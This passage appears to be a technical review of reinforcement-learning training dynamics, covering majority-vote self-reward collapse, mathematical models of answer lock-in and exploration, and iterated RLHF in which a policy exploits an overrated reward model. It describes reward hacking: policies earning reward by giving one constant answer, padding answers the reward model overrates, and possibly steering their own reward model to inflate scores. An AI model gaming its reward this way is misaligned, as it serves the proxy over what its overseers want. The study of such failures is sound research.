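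Training on one problem can also improve answers to others. When He and colleagues trained on single problems with an entropy reward, the policy's most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases. But training on a problem where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers could still correct the answer to a different problem. They also trained with majority votes on 32 problems where almost every initial vote was wrong, and accuracy on two competition sets improved.

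Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a few wrong labels do little harm unless their errors push the parameters in the same direction. An update adds up one gradient per problem, and all the gradients change the same parameters. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem.

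For $B$ vectors with root-mean-square length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$ between pairs, the length of the sum satisfies

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = Bs^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

If $\rho = 0$, the sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. If the vectors share a direction, it eventually grows as $B$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong vote, $\rho_e$ the alignment of their errors and $\rho_g$ the alignment of the true-label gradients. Count only the part of each error at right angles to the true-label update, and assume that these parts are as long as the true-label gradients. The size $R$ of the combined error, relative to the true-label update, is then given by

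$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}.$$

With 30% wrong votes and $\rho_g = 0.02$, the relative error is:

| Problems per update | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors but not shared ones. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for true-label gradients on Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems where the majority was correct. The alignment for the vote's errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

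Wilson and colleagues then compared whole majority-vote and true-label updates on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way. Sampling noise lowers the cosine, so even two true-label updates from different problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. After correcting for this noise, they estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote and true-label updates at 0.997 to 1.013 (the correction can push an estimate above 1). All the 95% intervals included 1.

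In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, the pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Flipping about 20% of the true labels at random gave a corrected cosine of 1.01. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly away from the true direction. A learned reward model gave 0.982 (interval 0.974 to 0.991), so its errors had a small shared component that larger batches would not remove.

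Majority-vote labels and true labels differed more in their training results than in their gradients. After 20 steps with 256 problems each, majority-vote training had raised single-answer accuracy on a standard test by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. The gap was larger for the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly made the policy give its existing majority answer more often, but it also corrected some wrong majorities. On the hardest problems, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities became right, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

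These findings are compatible with a later collapse. They cover only twenty updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' run peaked after 400 to 600. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps already had a small shared component, and they did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy after step 15. If a policy starts to give the same wrong answer to many problems, its errors share a direction, and the argument that they cancel out no longer applies.

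The gradient comparison also leaves out problems where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. In one batch, these made up 92 of the 256 problems. When every answer is wrong, training on the true label produces no update, but training on the majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. This is common on hard problems, where collapse also seems to come sooner.

The paper's other conditions are that each batch contains new and varied problems and that the current policy produces the labels. In the paper's tests, labels from the frozen starting model were almost as accurate, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that true labels would give.

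### What collapse costs on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on programming, instruction following and general knowledge as well as mathematics. The table shows the percentage scores of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 14,000 DAPO problems. The last column gives the scores for a remedy in which a slowly changing copy of the policy does the voting.

| Test | Before training | True labels | Majority vote | Vote by a slow copy |
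|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 85.1 | 64.1 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AMC) | 21.1 | 52.9 | 40.8 | 48.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 11.0 | 18.6 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 | 55.4 | 51.1 | 52.8 |

The main drawback outside mathematics was a smaller gain in general knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score for following instructions fell from 57.3% to 54.1%, but it fell to 53.1% with true labels, so collapse is probably not the cause. However, the tested models had not collapsed completely, since a policy that gave one answer to every problem could not score 64% on school arithmetic. These results therefore can't show what total collapse would do to other abilities.

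In one example from a majority-vote run, the policy correctly derived 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. It could still solve the problem but had learned to discard the result.

### Changing who votes

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to make a constant answer less rewarding. In the first, a larger model rephrases each problem, and the majority answer to one version becomes the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Rephrasing makes it harder for a policy to exploit the wording of a problem, but a policy that answers 1 to both versions still earns the maximum reward.

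In the second, the votes come from a *teacher*, a running average of earlier policies. At each update, the teacher keeps between 99% and 99.99% of its old parameters, a share that rises during training, and takes the rest from the current policy. If the policy suddenly switches to a constant answer, it earns little reward because the teacher still votes for other answers. This version stayed stable on both datasets. The protection depends on the teacher lagging behind the policy, since a teacher that also switched to the constant answer would start to reward it.

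Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the starting model before training. This also prevented collapse, and performance was similar to the peak reached with votes that changed during training. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels produce less of the update that true labels would produce, but this may only mean slower progress. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed teacher did worse than one that changed slowly. On school arithmetic, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 88.4% with the fixed teacher and 94.0% with the slowly changing one.

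In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reward an answer if its intermediate steps make its own result more likely than the competing results in the group. They intend this to stop a policy from earning rewards by answering 0 to everything. But if every answer in the group is 0, there are no competing results, so this part of the reward is at its maximum and only a separate exploration bonus discourages this.

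### Easier problems, smaller datasets and early stopping

Restricting the training data also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat et al. trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or by how strongly its answers agreed. Training on either subset did not collapse in three passes, and both performed about as well as training on the full set with true labels. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The KL divergence reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

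In both cases, the answers soon agree on most of the training problems, which leaves little to learn from. The average reward on the easy problems quickly settled around 0.9. These methods may therefore work partly by ending effective training before the policy learns to give the same answer to every problem.

For early stopping, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true labels to choose the best checkpoint. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the chosen checkpoint was close to the best for all of them. A developer who saves checkpoints often enough can return to one from before the collapse without having to predict it.

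A set this small is enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. If a policy gives one answer to each problem and solves 40% of them, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Comparing checkpoints on the same problems and sampling several answers to each reduces the noise, but a fall of two points could still go unnoticed. Early stopping also can't recover the gains that true labels would have brought after the peak.

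A developer without any labels could count how often the model gives the same final answer to unrelated problems. This would have exposed the policy that always answered 1, but it would miss a policy that settled on a different wrong answer for each problem.

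## Mathematical models of the majority-vote collapse

In the experiments, policies trained on their own majority votes improved for a while, and some then gave the same answer to every problem. Three papers from late 2026 model parts of this process, and all build on an effect that appears even with one question and two possible answers.

### One question with two answers

Let $p$ be the policy's probability of answer A and $1-p$ its probability of answer B. The policy samples three answers, and those in the majority receive a reward of 1. A sampled A is in the majority unless both other samples are B, so its expected reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. The expected reward of a sampled B is $1-p^2$.

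Training changes the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under REINFORCE, a rewarded A raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded B lowers it in proportion to $p$. Weighting both effects by how often each answer occurs gives the average push on $z$:

$$F(z) = p(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] - (1-p)\,p\,\big[1-p^2\big] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Training moves the policy towards A when $p > 1/2$ and towards B when $p < 1/2$, regardless of which answer is correct. With three samples, GRPO multiplies the update by $\sqrt 2$, which speeds up training without changing its direction.

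The push is weak near $p=1/2$, peaks at 0.096 when $p$ is about 0.79, and weakens again near certainty. It is 0.048 at $p=0.6$ and 0.010 at $p=0.99$. For $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, the slope $F'(z)$ is positive, so a small shift towards A makes the next push more favourable to A. Outside that range, the slope is negative and the effect of a small shift fades.

### How shared parameters can spread one answer

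If every question had its own parameters, each would settle on its own majority answer, and different questions would keep different answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* adds one parameter $v$ that all $N$ questions share:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ affects only question $i$, and $v$ stands for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects each question. Each $u_i$ receives only a $1/N$ share of the training signal, while $v$ receives the average signal from all the questions. With learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds change on average at the rate

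$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The coupling is squared because it enters once when the questions move $v$ and again when $v$ moves the questions.

Suppose half the questions lean towards A with log-odds $a$ and the other half towards B with log-odds $-a$. Their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance shifts all of them by a small amount $w$, the average push becomes $\frac12[F(a+w)-F(a-w)] \approx F'(a)\,w$, so

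$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

The shift grows exponentially as long as the policy is less than 79% sure of its answers. Meanwhile each question becomes surer at the rate $da/dt = \eta F(a)/N$, which eventually stops the growth. With more questions this takes longer. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating shows that, starting from log-odds $a_0$, the shift grows in total by a factor of

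$$\left(\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a_0)}\right)^{\lambda^2 N}, \qquad F_{\max} = \frac{1}{6\sqrt3} \approx 0.096.$$

The policy collapses if the shift becomes large enough to overturn the answers on the other side. If sampling noise creates an initial shift of size $\delta$, the critical number of questions is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F_{\max}/F(a_0)]}.$$

For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a policy that starts with 62% confidence in each answer, the shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions, 13 with 500 and about 170 with 1,000. In simulations with these values, half the runs collapsed at $N = 536$. Across different couplings, $N_c$ scaled as $\lambda^{-2.2}$, close to the predicted inverse square. The paper attributes the difference to the noise, which also depends on $\lambda$. Policies that started with more than 79% confidence never collapsed, even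 when trained ten times as long.

The model explains why He and colleagues could train safely on 128 problems but not on 512, and it fits the collapse that began halfway through the first pass over DAPO. When $N$ is far above $N_c$, the questions barely sharpen on their own, and the shift grows at a rate that no longer depends on $N$. The shift grows faster on harder problems, because its growth rate is 3.5 times as high when the policy is undecided as when it is 73% sure.

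The effect of group size is harder to reconcile with the experiments. In the simulations, increasing the group size from 3 to 16 samples per question raised $N_c$ from 548 to 1,557, whereas He and colleagues found that runs with larger groups collapsed sooner. $N_c$ determines whether a run collapses, not how fast, so the two results concern different things, but the simulations give no reason to expect larger groups to be worse.

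The basic model also can't explain why accuracy on new problems rises at first, because its questions affect each other only by pushing towards a common answer. An extended version adds a second coupling, in which sharpening the policy's answer distribution on one question makes its most likely answers to other questions even more likely. This coupling protects against collapse, and if it is strong enough, collapse doesn't occur however many questions there are.

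### Removing the shared direction from a small transformer

The paper tested the mechanism on a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Given six digits, the network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it trained on its own majority votes. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training problems ended with the same answer. In collapsed runs, accuracy on new problems fell to chance, for example from 82% to 50%.

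A second version of the network processed each input twice, once as given and once with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. This removes the shared direction, because any change that shifts all outputs equally cancels in the subtraction. A bias added after the subtraction restored the shared direction at a chosen strength, measured relative to how strongly a training step on one problem changes the output for that problem.

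| Strength of the restored shared direction | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The zero in the first row is only limited evidence for the mechanism, because the subtraction forces the network to give opposite answers to an input and its exchanged version. Each answer must therefore occur equally often across all possible inputs, and the network could collapse only by treating the training problems differently from their exchanged versions. The increase with bias strength is better evidence, although the bias also removes the requirement that the two answers be opposite.

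Another experiment used the ordinary network and rewarded it for using both answers equally often across a batch. Without this bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed. With a bonus weight of 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs did, as the theory predicts, but accuracy still fell to about chance because the networks confidently followed an arbitrary rule that split the problems evenly between the two answers.

Measurements of the network before training were of limited use for predicting collapse. They ranked runs by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. But the paper's predictions from these measurements matched what most runs in each setting did 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have matched 73% of the time. One network started with such high confidence in its answers that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In another network,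 the protective coupling dropped from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data, so its initial value was soon of little use for prediction.

### Why undoing lock-in takes more exploration than preventing it

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a single question with several possible answers. It uses "collapse" to mean that the policy nearly always gives the same answer to this question. *Lock-in* is a clearer name here, because this behavior differs from giving one answer to every question and is harmless if the answer is right.

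They ask how much *exploration*, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over many answers, prevents lock-in. In their simplest model, the reward for answer $i$ is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is $p_i$. The exploration term pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac1n - p_i\Big).$$

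With two answers, the first term equals $F$ for one and $-F$ for the other, so this is the same push as before. The coefficient $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

For most values of $c$ this has two solutions, one above $M = 1/2$ and one below. The higher one is stable, and a policy that has locked in stays there. The lower one is a tipping point. If the leading answer starts above it, the policy locks in, and if it starts below, exploration makes the answers equal again. For ten answers:

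| $c$ | Leading answer's share after lock-in | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | any lead is enough |
| 0.15 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.30 | no lock-in | none |

An undecided policy therefore stays undecided until $c$ falls below $1/n = 0.10$. Once the policy has locked in, however, it stays locked in until $c$ exceeds $\frac{n}{4(n-1)} = 0.278$, where the leading answer's share drops suddenly from 50% to 10%. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on where the policy started, an effect called *hysteresis*. With only two answers, both thresholds equal 0.5 and the effect disappears.

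Exploration is therefore easiest early in training, before one answer has a large lead. But it treats all answers alike, so in this model it never changes their order. It can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot make it the majority answer.

### Slow ramps and a test with written solutions

To test the thresholds, Hwang and Hwang changed $c$ slowly while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, so they could calculate its answer probabilities exactly. In one ramp they started from a locked-in policy and raised $c$ over 900 steps, and in the other they started from an undecided policy and lowered $c$. They recorded lock-in or release when it affected more than half the questions.

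The first row of the table uses the agreement reward from the model, with thresholds adjusted for groups of 16 samples. The other rows use the majority-vote reward, with thresholds computed numerically. In the last row, the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, but the exploration term is unchanged.

| Reward | Lock-in, predicted | Lock-in, observed | Release, predicted | Release, observed |
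|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.088 | 0.103 to 0.119 (4 runs) | 0.243 | 0.240 to 0.243 (4 runs) |
| Majority vote | 0.363 | 0.529 and 0.547 | 0.766 | 0.736 and 0.704 |
| Majority vote, divided | 0.806 | 1.396 and 1.111 | 1.587 | 1.393 and 1.502 |

With the agreement reward, the predicted release point was almost exact, but lock-in came 17% to 36% earlier than predicted, probably because of sampling noise. As $c$ falls, the tipping point approaches the undecided policy, so noise can push the policy past it more easily. At $c = 0.108$, a letter only has to rise from 10% to about 13% to cross it. The predictions were less accurate for majority votes. In one of the two runs with divided rewards, lock-in and release came at practically the same value of $c$, so that run showed no hysteresis.

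The 64 questions shared the same trainable parameters, so they were not 64 independent tests. In the downward ramps, every question ended up with the same most likely letter, and accuracy was 12% in the ramps that used the majority-vote reward. The model with a shared direction would predict this common outcome, although Hwang and Hwang's equations treat each question separately.

Dividing the rewards matters because it changes how much exploration is needed. Suppose that exploration takes the form of a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c_b$ times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. Close to lock-in, a typical group of $G$ samples that still affects training has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. Each copy earns a reward of 1, while the other answer earns no reward but has a bonus larger by $c_b\ln(G-1)$. The other answer gains ground if

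$$c_b > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)},$$

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. If training first divides the rewards by their standard deviation, 0.331 in this group, the difference in reward grows from 1 to 3.02, and undoing lock-in takes a coefficient of 1.55. Preventing it takes 1.38.

Hwang and Hwang also tested these values on written solutions, the only such test in the three papers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with groups of eight. Without a bonus, the policy locked into one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems that had not started close to lock-in. With $c_b = 0.6$ added before the division, this share fell to 2% or less in all six runs. With the same bonus added after the division, the share was 62% to 77%. Tests with other coefficients showed that the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

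However, preventing lock-in also removed most of the benefit of training. Single-answer accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1% without the bonus but only to 36.5% with it. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it, but this is useful only if some other method can pick out the correct answer.

### Which answer a question locks into

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, predict the answer itself. They say that a question has locked in when one answer reaches 95% probability. Let $\zeta = \ln(p_1/p_2)$ be the gap between the leading answer and the runner-up. Near a tie, the average vote widens the gap at a rate $r\zeta$, and the random votes add noise with variance $v$. If $\eta$ is the effective size of one step and time is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, then approximately

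$$d\zeta = r\,\zeta\,dt + \sqrt{\eta v}\;dB,$$

where $B$ is a standard random walk in continuous time. Training amplifies early noise for longer than late noise, so the first few votes matter most. Dividing out this growth leaves the initial gap $\zeta_0$ plus a normally distributed error, and the sign of the result decides the winner:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right), \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty v(t)\,e^{-2\int_0^t r(s)\,ds}\,dt.$$

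$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is exact in the limit of small steps, if every answer has its own parameter.

For example, suppose three answers start at 42%, 38% and 20%, so that $\zeta_0 = 0.10$. With eight votes per step, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.46. The runner-up wins 25% of the time if $\eta = 0.1$ and 1.5% if $\eta = 0.01$. A smaller $\eta$ favours the leader because the result averages over more votes.

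In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of the third answer also changes the gap between the first two. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. They calculate it from the *kernel*, a table that records how much a training step on each answer changes the others. The kernel comes from the network's gradients before training. Spillover shifts the point at which the race is even:

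$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B_K}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma_K}\right).$$

Here $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise recalculated with spillover, and $B_K$ is the accumulated effect of spillover on the gap. For one of the paper's illustrative kernels, $B_K = -0.083$, and the runner-up's chances in the example rise from 25% to 45% with the larger step and from 1.5% to 36% with the smaller one. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not the spillover, so ignoring spillover causes a larger error when the step is smaller.

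### How accurate the predictions were

Hwang and colleagues trained three language models on questions with ten lettered options, usually one question at a time. Before training, they measured each kernel, simulated 2,000 runs with it held fixed, and saved the predictions. They later scored these with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. They included only runs with an uncertain outcome, where the leader's predicted chance of losing was from 1% to 99%.

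In new settings with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the simulation scored 0.149. A statistical model that used only the starting probabilities scored 0.224, even though it was fitted to the outcomes themselves. The next table compares the simulation with the two formulas on runs where a check before training indicated that no third answer would overtake the leading two.

| Model | Runs | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
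|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,256 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 416 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,164 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

The formula with spillover did almost as well as the simulation and took a fraction of a second per run. Without spillover, the formula did only slightly better than always predicting 50% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and worse for Llama-3.2-1B. The check excluded between 0.5% and 14% of the scored runs, depending on the setting. Among those with at least three close answers, a third answer won 31% to 61% of the time, which a formula for two answers can't predict.

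The simulation ranked questions well, but its probabilities were unreliable. They were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for Qwen2.5-7B. For all three models, they failed the calibration test that Hwang and colleagues had set in advance.

They also trained on sets of up to 64 questions together. In the sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained on separately. A simulation that included the effects between questions had predicted 67%. Sharing parameters therefore made the initial leader lose on more questions.

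### What carries over to full-scale training

The shared-direction model predicts whether a set of questions will collapse together, the exploration model predicts how much exploration prevents or undoes lock-in, and the kernel law predicts which answer each question will lock into. None of the three has predicted the step at which a large training run collapses. The shared-direction model gives a growth rate, but converting it into a number of steps requires knowing the coupling and the size of the initial noise. Hwang and colleagues simulated when single questions would lock in, but in the real runs the questions locked in earlier because the kernel grew late in training.

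Nobody has measured the coupling $\lambda$ in a pretrained language model and used it to test $N_c$. If He and colleagues' critical number lies between 128 and 512 problems, then $\lambda^2\ln[F_{\max}/F(a_0)]$ should lie between about 0.005 and 0.02 under plain gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, the simulated critical number was about nine times as high, so the product would have to be larger. A measurement well outside these ranges would count against the model.

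Treating questions separately is hard to justify in a large run. In the sets of 64, only 8% of the total push on a question's gap came from its own update, and the rest came from other questions. The formula that added their average effect correctly predicted most of the change from sharing parameters, but its predictions became overconfident as the sets grew. It doesn't account for questions that lock in early and push the others towards their own, partly random, winners.

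Keeping the kernel fixed is more reasonable for a short race than for a collapse hundreds of steps later. Hwang and colleagues found that the initial kernel predicted the effect of one step to within 7% when they used 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large-scale training, the error was at least twice the predicted change, because rounding moved the outputs by more than the step did. They therefore used 32-bit precision for their experiments.

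The kernel law also assumes that each answer is a single token, that training uses no clipping or KL penalty, and that every update uses fresh samples. Outdated samples require a separate feedback model. Within these limits, a developer could use the law before training to find questions whose outcome is still open, and provide a small number of correct labels for those. For problems with long written solutions, nobody has yet shown how to measure the kernel between final answers.

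## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

A developer who can get new labels during training can also use them to repair the reward model. In *iterated training*, the policy generates answers, people or a trusted model label them, and the developer refits the reward model with the new labels. The policy then trains against the refitted model, and the cycle repeats. Because the new labels cover the policy's latest answers, each refit should move the validity region along with the policy. Importance-weighted refitting, which Ackermann and colleagues tested, serves the same purpose but reuses old labels.

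### How a policy influences its next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the cycle can fail because the policy's own answers determine what the reward model learns. They describe training as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, moves first. The reward model then responds with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the labels on the policy's answers. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, the quantity at stake over the whole cycle is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

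$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest of the gradient, the *parameter-steering term*, captures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score. PPO and similar methods leave this term out.

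Including the term is equivalent to giving each answer an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g \cdot I(x,y), \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on one answer and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The vector $I$ shows how the fitted parameters would shift if this answer had slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the scores with respect to those parameters. Their product estimates how much the average score would change after the next refit if this answer were labelled, and it is usually negative for an overrated answer.

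Without this adjustment, the policy moves towards overrated answers, and the reward model then learns mostly from those. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*.

### A loop with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. One is good and has a true reward of 1. The other is a padded version, twice as long, with a true reward of 0.5. The reward model has a single parameter $w$ and scores the answers $w$ and $2w$, so it can only reward or punish length. The labels are the true rewards. If the policy gives the padded answer with probability $p$, refitting minimises

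$$(1-p)(w-1)^2 + p\,(2w-0.5)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1+3p}.$$

Suppose that after each refit, the policy moves to the optimum under a KL penalty of weight 0.5, measured from its previous version. Each move raises the log-odds of padding by $2w$.

| Round | Share of padded answers | Score of the good answer | Score of the padded answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.95 |
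| 2 | 34% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each refit brings the padded answer's score closer to its true reward. But the reward model can only lower that score by lowering $w$, which pushes the good answer's score even further below its true reward. The padded answer still scores higher than the good one in every round. In the limit, the reward model scores everything the policy writes correctly, but the policy's true reward is at its minimum.

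The steering term would reverse this. The average score is $(1+p)w$. With $w$ held fixed, more padding raises the score at the rate $w$, which is 0.77 in the first round. But more padding also lowers $w$ at the next refit, which changes the score at the rate $-3(1+p)/(1+3p)^2$, or −1.95 in the first round. The two rates add up to $-2/(1+3p)^2$, which is negative for every $p$, so a policy that followed the full gradient would stop padding.

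Other simple changes would also break the loop. With an adjustable constant, the reward model would fit both answers exactly. If labellers compared the two answers directly, they would prefer the good one and $w$ would become negative. Gauthier and colleagues extend their formulas to comparisons between the policy's answers and a reference policy's, and a steering term appears there too. Its presence shows that the usual gradient is incomplete, but it doesn't show that a collapse must follow.

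A policy that plans for its effect on its own reward model could learn to make that model score its answers too high on average. Training the reward model on score labels prevents this if the model has an adjustable constant and minimises squared error without regularisation. The best fit then has an average error of zero on the policy's answers, so the policy can raise its next average score only by raising the true reward. Training on comparisons doesn't prevent it, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores.

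### Capacity and memory in a small network

Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea on a policy that picks a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward is a narrow peak of height 10. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent labelled points, five of them new. The policy approached the peak, then drifted away and never reached it. With a steering correction, it converged to the peak. The pattern held across five random seeds.

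A larger reward model, with 256 units per layer, nearly eliminated the collapse without any correction. A memory of 50 labelled points covers only the last ten rounds. Extending it to 500 points, or 100 rounds, didn't reliably help, but keeping every labelled point did, and the policy then came close to the peak.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that there is a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in a training run, and it was false at all of them. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that used $H^{-1}$, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.956.

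### The correction and its cost

Their method, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds the steering term to the reward with a weight $\gamma$. The exact term requires inverting $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. This is impractical for a large network, so they replace it with

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the true reward. The replacement lowers the reward of overrated answers, especially those whose scores are easy to change. In the two-answer example with $\gamma = 0.4$, it changes the first-round scores from 0.77 and 1.54 to 0.86 and −0.12.

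This version requires computing only one extra gradient per answer, but it also needs the true reward of every answer it adjusts. The small-network experiment used this version, so the corrected policy's training used true rewards directly, while the standard policy's training used them only through the reward model. A developer who had those true rewards could train on them instead.

A variant that needs no true rewards during policy training replaces the unknown error with the change in the answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If a refit has just lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated. But once the reward model stops changing, the correction is zero even if the model is still wrong, as it is in the limit of the two-answer example.

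The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. The reward model then updated only its last layer, using a comparison of that answer with a reference answer. On 817 questions that test truthfulness, a judge model chose the version with true rewards over standard iterated training in 440 cases and the reverse in 256, a win rate of 63.2% without ties. The less resource-intensive version won 242 to 201, or 54.6%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (a two-sided test would give 0.057). All three models' scores on a standard general-knowledge test stayed at about 49%.

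These results don't show that standard retraining caused a collapse, because the comparison left out the starting policy. The choice of true reward also complicates the results, because the labels depended on the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to each answer. The more successful correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. It also made the policy more cautious. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state, "the United what?", the corrected policy said it had no information. The judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements, so cautious answers could win comparisons.

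### When fresh labels helped

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all settings used eight random seeds.

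Retraining reduced overoptimization when the policy restarted from the reference in every round. In the first round, the true reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with every method of combining the data. The gap between proxy and true reward also narrowed, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

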